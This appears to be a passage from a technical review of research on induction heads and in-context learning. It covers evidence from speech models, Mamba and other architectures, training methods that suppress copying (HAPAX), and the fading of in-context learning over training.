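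Transformers can also process sound if another network first converts it into tokens. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) studied SpiritLM, a version of Llama 2 7B trained further on mixed sequences of text and speech, in which each speech token represents 25 milliseconds of audio. The prompt contained written sentences paired with recordings, followed by a new sentence for the model to read aloud. A single example improved the model's performance, even when it shared no words with the new sentence.

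Pouw and colleagues measured prefix matching separately for text and speech tokens, this time in the task prompts, and took the 50 highest-scoring heads for each. The two lists shared 25 heads. Ablating the heads on either list sharply reduced the model's ability to produce the right words, while ablating 50 random heads had only a small effect. Ablating just the 25 heads found only on the speech list had about as much effect as ablating all 50 on that list.

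Examples spoken at double speed made the model perform worse. The researchers suggest that slower speech contains more repeated tokens, which gives induction heads more to match, but they have not tested this explanation.

The behavior thus extends to tokens that do not represent words. It may not have developed independently, however, because SpiritLM started from a text model that already had induction heads. SpiritLM's prefix-matching scores on random text are lower than Llama 2's, so training on speech may have weakened those heads. The ablation result is also ambiguous, because setting 50 heads to zero could damage the model's ability to produce intelligible speech at all, which would look the same as a failure to learn from the examples.

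### Little evidence from the largest models

There is little published evidence about induction heads in the models that companies sell. OPT-66B, from 2022, is still among the largest models in which researchers have scored every head. Crosbie and Shutova ablated induction heads in models with up to 20 billion parameters. Outside researchers need a model's weights to run such tests and its training checkpoints to study when the heads formed. Companies rarely release either for their strongest models.

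The largest transformers probably have induction heads, since transformers of every smaller size seem to have them and the heads still lower the loss on repeated text. Their role in the largest models is much harder to infer, especially since, in the models Yin and Steinhardt studied, induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than function vector heads did, but by a smaller margin as model size increased.

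### State space models

Networks without attention heads provide a stronger test of universality. State space models, of which Mamba is the best known, read a text from left to right and keep a running summary called the state. Mamba's state has a fixed size, whereas a transformer's memory grows with the text because it stores keys and values for every earlier token. The fixed size saves computation, but Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, point out that Mamba often does poorly at in-context learning and at retrieving information from long texts.

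Each Mamba layer combines information from different positions in two ways:

$$c_i = \text{SiLU}\bigl(\text{Conv}(x_i, x_{i-1}, x_{i-2}, x_{i-3})\bigr), \qquad h_i = F_a(c_i) \circ h_{i-1} + F_b(c_i)$$

The first is a short convolution, a weighted sum of the inputs $x$ at the current position and the three before it, with the same weights at every position. SiLU is a simple nonlinear function. The second is the state $h_i$. The term $F_a(c_i)$ determines how much of the old state to keep, and $F_b(c_i)$ determines what to add. To produce its output, the layer multiplies the state by a vector computed from $c_i$, which plays a similar role to a query in an attention head.

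Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, looked for an induction circuit in a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. They ran the model on sequences of the form A B … A and replaced one part of the computation at a time with its value from a sequence where B was different. The state in layer 17 mattered most, layer 20 mattered somewhat, and most other layers had little effect. Working backward from layer 17, they found that information about the pair entered the state one token *after* B, and that the short convolution had combined A and B at that position.

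In the text "Mrs Dursley smiled. Mrs", the two circuits would work as follows:

| Step | Standard transformer circuit | Mamba circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Connect the two words | A previous-token head copies "Mrs" to the position of "Dursley" | The convolution combines "Mrs" and "Dursley" at the position of "smiled" |
| Keep the connection | In the residual stream at "Dursley" | In the state of layer 17 |
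| Retrieve it | The induction head attends from the second "Mrs" to "Dursley" | The second "Mrs" determines what the layer reads from the state |

Wang and colleagues call the delay the "off-by-one" motif and do not know what it is for. In principle, the layer could add the pair to the state as soon as it reached "Dursley".

They also compared the features of this Mamba model with those of Pythia-160M, which was trained on the same dataset. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features, and looked for the closest match in Mamba to each Pythia feature. The average correlation was 0.74, against 0.76 between two Pythia models with different random seeds, so changing the architecture made little more difference than changing the seed. However, the best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, which two models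 trained on the same text would probably share. They compared the circuits only qualitatively, so there is no similar figure for how closely the circuits agree.

### Seven architectures on a recall task

The Mamba circuit came from one trained model. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models of seven designs on the same task and compared their mechanisms. Each input listed key-value pairs and then repeated one key, and the model had to give that key's value. For example, the answer to "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" is 3. The main experiment used 32 pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens.

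To find the mechanism, the researchers changed the relevant key in the list so that the model could no longer find the answer. They then replaced the second layer's input at a single position with what it had received there before the change. If restoring the position of the value (here, the 3) brings back the answer, the first layer must have recorded there which key came before, as a previous-token head does. If restoring the final position brings back the answer instead, the first layer had already completed the lookup.

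The largest models gave the correct answer the following probabilities:

| Architecture | Original input | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Based | 99% | 99% | 7% |
| Mamba | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| DeltaNet | 85% | 1% | 85% |
| Hyena | 30% | 2% | 30% |
| BaseConv | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| H3 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The Based architecture, which alternates short convolutions with a form of attention that needs less compute, learned the same two-step mechanism as the transformer. Mamba and DeltaNet did the lookup within one layer and were somewhat less accurate. H3 failed completely, and Hyena and BaseConv did poorly.

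Arora and colleagues then looked inside Mamba's layers. In nine of the ten models that learned the task to any degree, the first layer's convolution had carried the key past its value to the *next* key in the list, and the state then did the retrieval. Wang's team found the same delay in a Mamba model trained on ordinary text, so it seems to come from the architecture and not from the artificial task.

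Mamba failed when its convolution had a window of one token, which covers only the current position. A window of two tokens was enough for it to succeed. Hyena also has a short convolution, however, so access to the preceding token is necessary here but not sufficient.

A second task used artificial sequences in which a related key and value could be several tokens apart, as in "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", where the answer is "John". Mamba did best of the seven designs. Without its short convolutions, it still gave the correct answer a probability of 93%, but it switched to the transformer's method, in which one layer records the key at the position of the value and the next layer retrieves it.

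### The same algorithm or the same task

Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm, but they describe it so generally that almost any solution would qualify. To predict "Dursley" after a second "Mrs", a model has to connect "Mrs" with "Dursley" at some point and use the second "Mrs" to retrieve that connection. Looking for these steps in a model that already solves the task is a weak test by Mayo's standard, because the search was almost certain to succeed.

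Arora and colleagues initially classed Mamba's method as something other than induction. They reclassified it as induction after finding that the convolution makes the connection before the state retrieves it, which met their two-stage definition. The change is reasonable, but it makes universality easier to confirm, much as fuzzy matching did for the 2022 thesis. The definition that Olsson and colleagues used cannot be applied to Mamba, which has no attention heads to score.

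The models differ in the details, so a more detailed description of the mechanism may not hold for all of them. A transformer stores the connection at the second word of the pair, Mamba usually stores it one token later, and GPT-2's position-based circuit copies a position instead of a word. The task therefore has several solutions, and the architecture influences which one a model learns. Even when a good solution exists, training may not find it, as H3 shows.

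Mamba's behavior without convolutions is better evidence for universality. Its design does not require it to use two layers the way a transformer does, but it learned to do so on the second task when it could not use the convolutions it normally relies on. It failed at simple recall without them, so whether it converges on the transformer's method depends on the training data.

The convolution window also provides a good test of the circuit theory, which holds that a model must connect neighboring tokens before it can look one of them up. In the smeared-key experiment, Olsson and colleagues gave one-layer transformers access to the preceding token, and the models' token-loss difference improved. When Arora and colleagues removed that access in a different architecture, recall collapsed. Together, these results support the explanation of why induction needs its parts more than they support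 a general tendency of networks to converge.

Neither Mamba study measured the token-loss difference, so the role of induction in state space models remains untested. One could train Mamba on ordinary text with convolution windows of one and two tokens and compare how much each model gains from context. If the gains were similar, the model would probably have learned another mechanism, as it did on the second task. A large gap would suggest that Mamba's use of context depends on connecting adjacent words, as one would expect from the 2022 thesis.

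## Whether later in-context learning depends on the phase change

Transformers of many kinds form induction heads, but this doesn't show that their later abilities depend on those heads. Induction heads could be the cause of few-shot learning, meaning that they do the work themselves. They could be a precursor, which has to form first even if the finished model no longer uses it. Or they could be a by-product of repetitive text, in which case few-shot learning would develop without them. Ablation and changes to training test these possibilities differently:

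| Role of induction heads | Ablating them in a finished model | Suppressing them throughout training |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Few-shot accuracy falls | Few-shot accuracy stays low |
| Precursor | Little change | Few-shot accuracy rises late or stays low |
| By-product | Little change | Few-shot accuracy rises on time |

Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads are an early version of function vector heads. Ablation cannot test this, because it gives the same result whether a head is a precursor or a by-product. A fall in accuracy after ablation can also mislead, because another mechanism might have developed in the head's place if it had never formed.

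Some other abilities do have precursors. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, by Kerem Şahin of Northeastern University and colleagues, cites a study in which models that fill in missing words suddenly developed attention patterns that follow grammar. The models needed those patterns to acquire grammatical abilities later.

### Training against copying

Şahin and colleagues first tried to suppress induction heads directly, by adding a penalty for prefix-matching attention to the training loss. When they computed the penalty on random sequences, the model learned to avoid that attention pattern on those sequences but still copied natural text. When they computed it on the training text, prefix-matching scores fell everywhere, but the model could still copy random sequences because its heads read the same information from a neighboring position. A low prefix-matching score therefore doesn't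 prove that a model cannot copy.

They also reset the weights of any head whose score passed 0.3. A model with 160 million parameters then formed three times as many induction heads as usual. Training still produced copying as long as copying helped predict the data.

Their solution, HAPAX, changes the reward instead. The name comes from *hapax legomenon*, the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model still reads the whole text, but a token does not count toward the loss if it completes a pair of tokens that has already occurred in the same context. If $U$ is the set of positions that remain, the loss is

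$$L = -\frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{t \in U} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

In the text "Mrs Dursley smiled. Mrs Dursley left", the second "Dursley" does not count toward the loss, because "Mrs Dursley" has occurred before. The word "left" does count, because "Dursley left" is new. An induction head would promote "smiled" there and raise the loss. The same is true at every position that counts, because the rule leaves out every token that copying could predict correctly. HAPAX therefore penalizes copying as well as removing the reward for it.

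The researchers trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with 1 billion parameters, using the Pythia settings and 41.7 billion tokens. The rule excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the HAPAX model's loss. A stricter variant excluded 52.5% because it also covered pairs that resembled an earlier pair, such as ones that differ by a space before a word. As a control, the researchers trained a model for 5,000 steps with as many exclusions as HAPAX, but at random positions.

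At the end of training, the HAPAX model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary one at continuing a repeated random sequence, and the stricter variant was 89% less accurate. The control shows that having fewer tokens to learn from does not fully explain this. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued such sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, the control 93.5% and the HAPAX model 13.3%.

### Few-shot accuracy without the jump

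The HAPAX model did much worse than the ordinary model on extractive tasks. Its accuracy at choosing the first of three listed items was 19.1%, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model. But on 34 abstractive tasks with five examples each, the two models had similar average accuracies, 19.5% and 20.6%.

Even in an abstractive task, the answer can appear among the examples by chance. In one task, the model must name the instrument a musician plays. There are only four possible answers, so a model can do fairly well by repeating one it has just seen. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which none of the examples had the same answer as the question. The HAPAX model did better on this test, by 22.1% to 15.1%.

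| Type of task | Ordinary model | HAPAX model | Ordinary model, answer excluded | HAPAX model, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitals (8 tasks) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying whole passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
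| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Neither overall comparison is quite fair, because repeating answers raises a model's score in the first and lowers it in the second. The second may also favor a model that has learned to avoid repetition. In a later experiment with larger models, the HAPAX model judged whether a text was positive or negative with 28.8% accuracy in the first test and 86.7% in the second. A model that had learned the task should do well on both. But in the second test, all five examples carry the label that is wrong for the text being judged, so a model can answer correctly just by avoiding that label.

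Word forms, word meanings and translation provide a cleaner comparison, because the answer is almost never among the examples and both tests give nearly the same results. The HAPAX model did better in both categories, possibly because the ordinary model sometimes copies an earlier answer by mistake. For example, the HAPAX model gave the correct past tense of a verb 78.2% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the ordinary model. The ordinary model's small lead in the first overall average comes entirely from the three tasks that classify whole passages. Without them, the HAPAX model averages about 20.4% and the ordinary model 18.8%.

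The timing counts against the precursor view. With the answer excluded, accuracy began to rise at about the same point in the ordinary and HAPAX models. In two repeated runs, it stayed below 3% until step 3,000, or about 6 billion tokens, and then rose in both. The ordinary models had finished their jump in the token-loss difference by step 1,600. If few-shot learning could begin only after the phase change, accuracy should have risen later in the HAPAX models.

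The heads also developed differently. In the ordinary model, the prefix-matching scores of 12 of the 128 heads quickly rose above 0.8 and then declined. In the HAPAX model, only one head passed 0.8, after a gradual rise over 1,800 steps. Six of its ten highest-scoring heads lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model. The HAPAX model still developed function vector heads and concept-level heads, and ablating the function vector heads reduced its accuracy on abstractive tasks.

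The comparison also shows that an ablation in one model can overstate how much few-shot learning depends on particular heads. Ablating just two previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero, but ablating previous-token heads did less harm in the HAPAX model and still less in the stricter variant. The ordinary model's dependence on a few such heads was apparently a result of how it was trained.

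### What the token-loss difference measures

In the repeated runs, the ordinary models' token-loss difference rose to 0.45 nats by step 1,600 and settled at 0.42, close to the value Olsson and colleagues reported. In the HAPAX models it stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, even as their accuracy on abstractive tasks improved. The measure is therefore a poor indicator of this kind of few-shot learning.

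Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the difference using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared. Its curve rose gradually and was statistically indistinguishable from the HAPAX model's. The jump thus consists mainly of better predictions of repeated pairs.

This explains much of the loss bump. Copying can predict nearly a third of the training tokens, so learning to copy immediately affects the average loss. For example, if it lowered the loss on those tokens by 1 nat, the average would fall by about 0.3 nats.

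This result supports Olsson and colleagues' thesis on the measure they chose. If most of the improvement came from other heads that form at the same time but don't copy, the token-loss difference should have jumped at the remaining positions too. However, HAPAX selects tokens, not heads, so it would also remove the training signal for any other mechanism that predicts repeated pairs. The experiment therefore cannot show that induction heads alone produce the jump.

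The same finding may help explain why Olsson and colleagues measured a loss difference of about 0.4 nats between tokens 50 and 500 in models of every size. Suppose copying can predict 10% of tokens at position 50 and 26% at position 500, because a longer context contains more pairs to repeat. If each successful copy saves 2.5 nats, the loss at position 500 is lower by $(0.26 - 0.10) \times 2.5 = 0.4$ nats in any model that copies well. A two-layer model can already do that, so additional layers would hardly change the difference.

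This explanation is incomplete, because a larger model predicts many repeated words well even without copying them, so each copy should improve its predictions less. HAPAX also covers only two model sizes. Computing the difference separately for repeated and new pairs, in models from two layers to 13 billion parameters, would show whether copying contributes the same amount at every size.

### How far the HAPAX result goes

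HAPAX weakened induction heads without eliminating them, so it is much stronger evidence against the need for the phase change than against the need for any induction at all. A defender of the precursor view could say that the one strong head that remained was enough. In the small models that Singh and colleagues studied in 2024, a single induction head was enough for the task. But if one slowly forming head is sufficient, later abilities do not depend on the abrupt formation of a dozen.

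Some prefix matching may be hard to remove. The researchers took the layer 4 output of the ordinary model at step 5,000, when the model had previous-token heads, and inserted it into the same model with its original random weights. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that responded most were later among the ordinary model's five strongest, and two of them seem to have had counterparts among the HAPAX model's top three. Random starting weights therefore give some heads a slight tendency toward induction. Previous-token heads can also form for reasons other than induction, such as joining the pieces of a word, and later heads can then use their output.

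The stricter variant came closer to removing copying, but its results are harder to interpret. Its average accuracy on abstractive tasks was 10.9%, or 12.8% with the answer excluded, both below the ordinary model. It did better than the ordinary model at translation (7.9% against 4.3%) and almost as well at naming capital cities (29.1% against 29.6%). The losses elsewhere could mean that some tasks need induction. They could also result from excluding over half the training tokens, many of which had nothing to do with exact copying. The random control does not show which explanation is right, because it excluded only 31.7% of tokens and stopped after 5,000 steps.

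The main results come from one random seed. The two repeat runs used other seeds, but also different hardware and a different number format, so they are not exact replications. They still showed the same pattern: the ordinary models had eight and nine heads above 0.8, and the HAPAX models had one and two.

A larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters and 52.4 billion training tokens, showed the same pattern. The HAPAX model averaged 25.2% on abstractive tasks, against 23.0% for the other model, and 30.3% against 18.4% with the answer excluded. It also did better in translation, at 13.3% to 9.6%, but its accuracy was again lower on every extractive task.

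These models are still small, and on many tasks neither did well. Both 1-billion-parameter models got fewer than 3% of synonyms right. The training runs were also short compared with the trillions of tokens that the makers of Llama use. A dependence that appears only in harder tasks or later in training would not have shown up.

### Adding induction instead of removing it

If induction heads cause few-shot learning, encouraging them might improve it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, influenced their formation by changing how much particular tokens counted in the training of a 3-million-parameter model. Giving more weight to tokens associated with induction made the heads form sooner and score higher, while suppressing those tokens almost entirely prevented the heads from forming.

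*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes a model that ordinarily formed induction heads at about step 7,000. The paper reports that giving extra weight to induction tokens for 500 steps made the heads form sooner when this began at step 4,000 or 5,000, but starting too early delayed the heads or stopped stable ones from forming.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested whether such pressure improves few-shot accuracy. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on natural text and, in some runs, added short snippets. Each snippet contained 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in either the original or reverse order. The chance of adding a snippet before each natural text fell steadily from 50% at the start of training to zero at the end. All models of a given size trained for the same number of steps, so the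 snippets replaced some natural text.

On 19 simple tasks with ten examples each, the models achieved the following average accuracy:

| Model size | Natural text only | Forward snippets | Reversed snippets | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 5.3% | 4.1% | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| 0.5 billion | 9.6% | 7.8% | 8.4% | 10.4% |
| 1 billion | 20.0% | 15.2% | 14.7% | 14.9% |

The snippets gave no consistent benefit, and in the largest model they were associated with clearly lower accuracy. They made almost no difference on 14 standard benchmarks. Perplexity on natural text was worse with snippets at every model size, although the gap shrank from about 4 points in the smallest models to 0.8 in the largest.

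Sabry and Belz conclude that a mechanism can become more visible without becoming "load-bearing" (something the model's performance depends on). They measured this dependence by ablating the highest-scoring induction heads in each layer. In the 1-billion-parameter model trained only on natural text, this lowered few-shot accuracy by 19.5% of its original value, compared with 4.0% for random heads. In the models trained with snippets, the fall was between 8.7% and 14.5%. One possible explanation is that early training on copying produces several induction heads that can replace one another.

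The results at 1 billion parameters support the conclusion less than they first seem to. In the two smaller sizes, models trained with snippets had slightly more induction heads, and these appeared in earlier layers. In the largest size, the natural-text model had more, with 12 heads showing some induction compared with six in the model trained on forward snippets. The model with better few-shot accuracy therefore had more induction heads, as we would expect if the heads helped. Also, more than half of the 19 tasks are extractive, such as choosing the first item in a list.

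The ablations are also noisy. In the smallest natural-text model, ablating random heads raised few-shot accuracy by 17%, though this is less than one percentage point. Because the snippets replaced natural text, the models that saw them had less chance to learn other things. The experiment is good evidence that practicing exact copying is not a shortcut to few-shot learning. It is weaker evidence that induction heads are a by-product. It cannot test whether they are a precursor, since every model formed them.

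### When in-context learning fades

Induction can also be a temporary stage. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated an experiment by Chan and colleagues but trained for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times longer. In this experiment, a model can either remember a character's label or look it up in the input. Every input contained labeled copies of the character the model had to label, so it could solve the task by lookup alone.

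To test for lookup, the researchers gave familiar characters new labels within the input. Accuracy on this test rose, peaked and then slowly declined, while the training loss kept falling. The decline appeared in models of different depths and in models trained on word representations from Llama. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reports a similar peak and slow decline in another classification task. A model can therefore lose few-shot abilities it has developed even as its loss falls.

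Several changes slowed the decline. It was more gradual with more characters, and it came later when a few characters were common and most were rare. Penalizing large weights seemed to stop it. Wider models kept their lookup accuracy longer, which led Singh and colleagues to suggest that lookup and memory compete for space in the residual stream. They did not test large language models, but they noted that natural text has many rare words, which may be why nobody had seen the same decline in models trained on it.

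### Induction heads with a new function

A later study, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), traced what happens to the heads when lookup fades. It used a two-layer attention-only transformer and inputs with two labeled characters. The model's final strategy combined memory and context. The model had stored each character's label but could output it only if that label appeared somewhere in the input.

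For example, character X might always have the label 24 in training, and character Y the label 25. The researchers then swap the labels, so that the input reads "X 25, Y 24, X". A model that looks up the answer in the input gives 25. A model that uses the mixed strategy gives 24, because it remembers that label from training and finds it in the input. During training, the models switched from answering 25 to answering 24.

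The induction heads in the second layer hardly changed during this switch. The heads in the first layer stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one, so the second-layer heads received different information. When the researchers inserted the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, the models still behaved as they had at those checkpoints, except at the beginning. When they fixed the first layer instead, the switch did not happen. A head can therefore stay in the same place and compute much the same thing while its role changes. Ablating it at the end of training would show that the model needs it, but not that the model still does induction.

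The two strategies also helped each other. On data that only lookup could solve, the model learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it a second layer from a model that had already reached the mixed strategy. Second layers from a model whose data had never rewarded lookup also made lookup easy to learn, but only if they came from the middle of that model's training.

A simplified model describes this relationship. Written with single numbers in place of vectors, its loss is

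$$L = \bigl[(1 - abc)^2 + \mu\bigr](1 - dbc)^2 + \alpha (ad)^2$$

Here $a$ stands for the first-layer behavior that lookup needs, $d$ for the behavior that the mixed strategy needs, and $b$ and $c$ for the second-layer parts that both use. Progress on either strategy strengthens $b$ and $c$, which helps the other. The last term penalizes having $a$ and $d$ at once. In the full version, $d$ has more components and grows more slowly, so lookup appears first. But lookup alone leaves a loss of $\mu$, while the mixed strategy can reach zero loss and eventually replaces lookup.

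This is the reverse of the dependence proposed in the precursor view. Models could learn the mixed strategy without learning induction first, on data where lookup never helped and even with a single layer. Lookup appeared quickly because part of the slower strategy was already forming. Some of the heads that Yin and Steinhardt saw change from induction heads into function vector heads might similarly use the same parts for an early function and a later one. If so, the order in which the two functions appear would not show that the first is necessary for the second.

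Other explanations of why in-context learning fades also treat it as a stage in learning something else. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that a model is always learning to memorize its training tasks, and that an unfinished version of the memorized solution happens to work on new tasks. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes an account in which models first learn to use the context because doing so is initially more accurate for rare classes. Neither account requires induction heads in particular.

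The simplified model also suggests how to prevent the decline. If $\mu$ is zero, lookup is as good as the mixed strategy, and it should last because it forms first. Singh and colleagues reasoned that lookup was at a disadvantage because the character in question and its labeled copy were in different handwriting. When they used the same image for both, lookup persisted in the small model and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one.

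Repeated words in a text are usually identical tokens, so this result is a reason to expect induction heads to last in language models. The ordinary models in the HAPAX experiment fit that expectation over their short training runs. Their highest prefix-matching scores declined after the initial peak, but the token-loss difference stayed close to its maximum.
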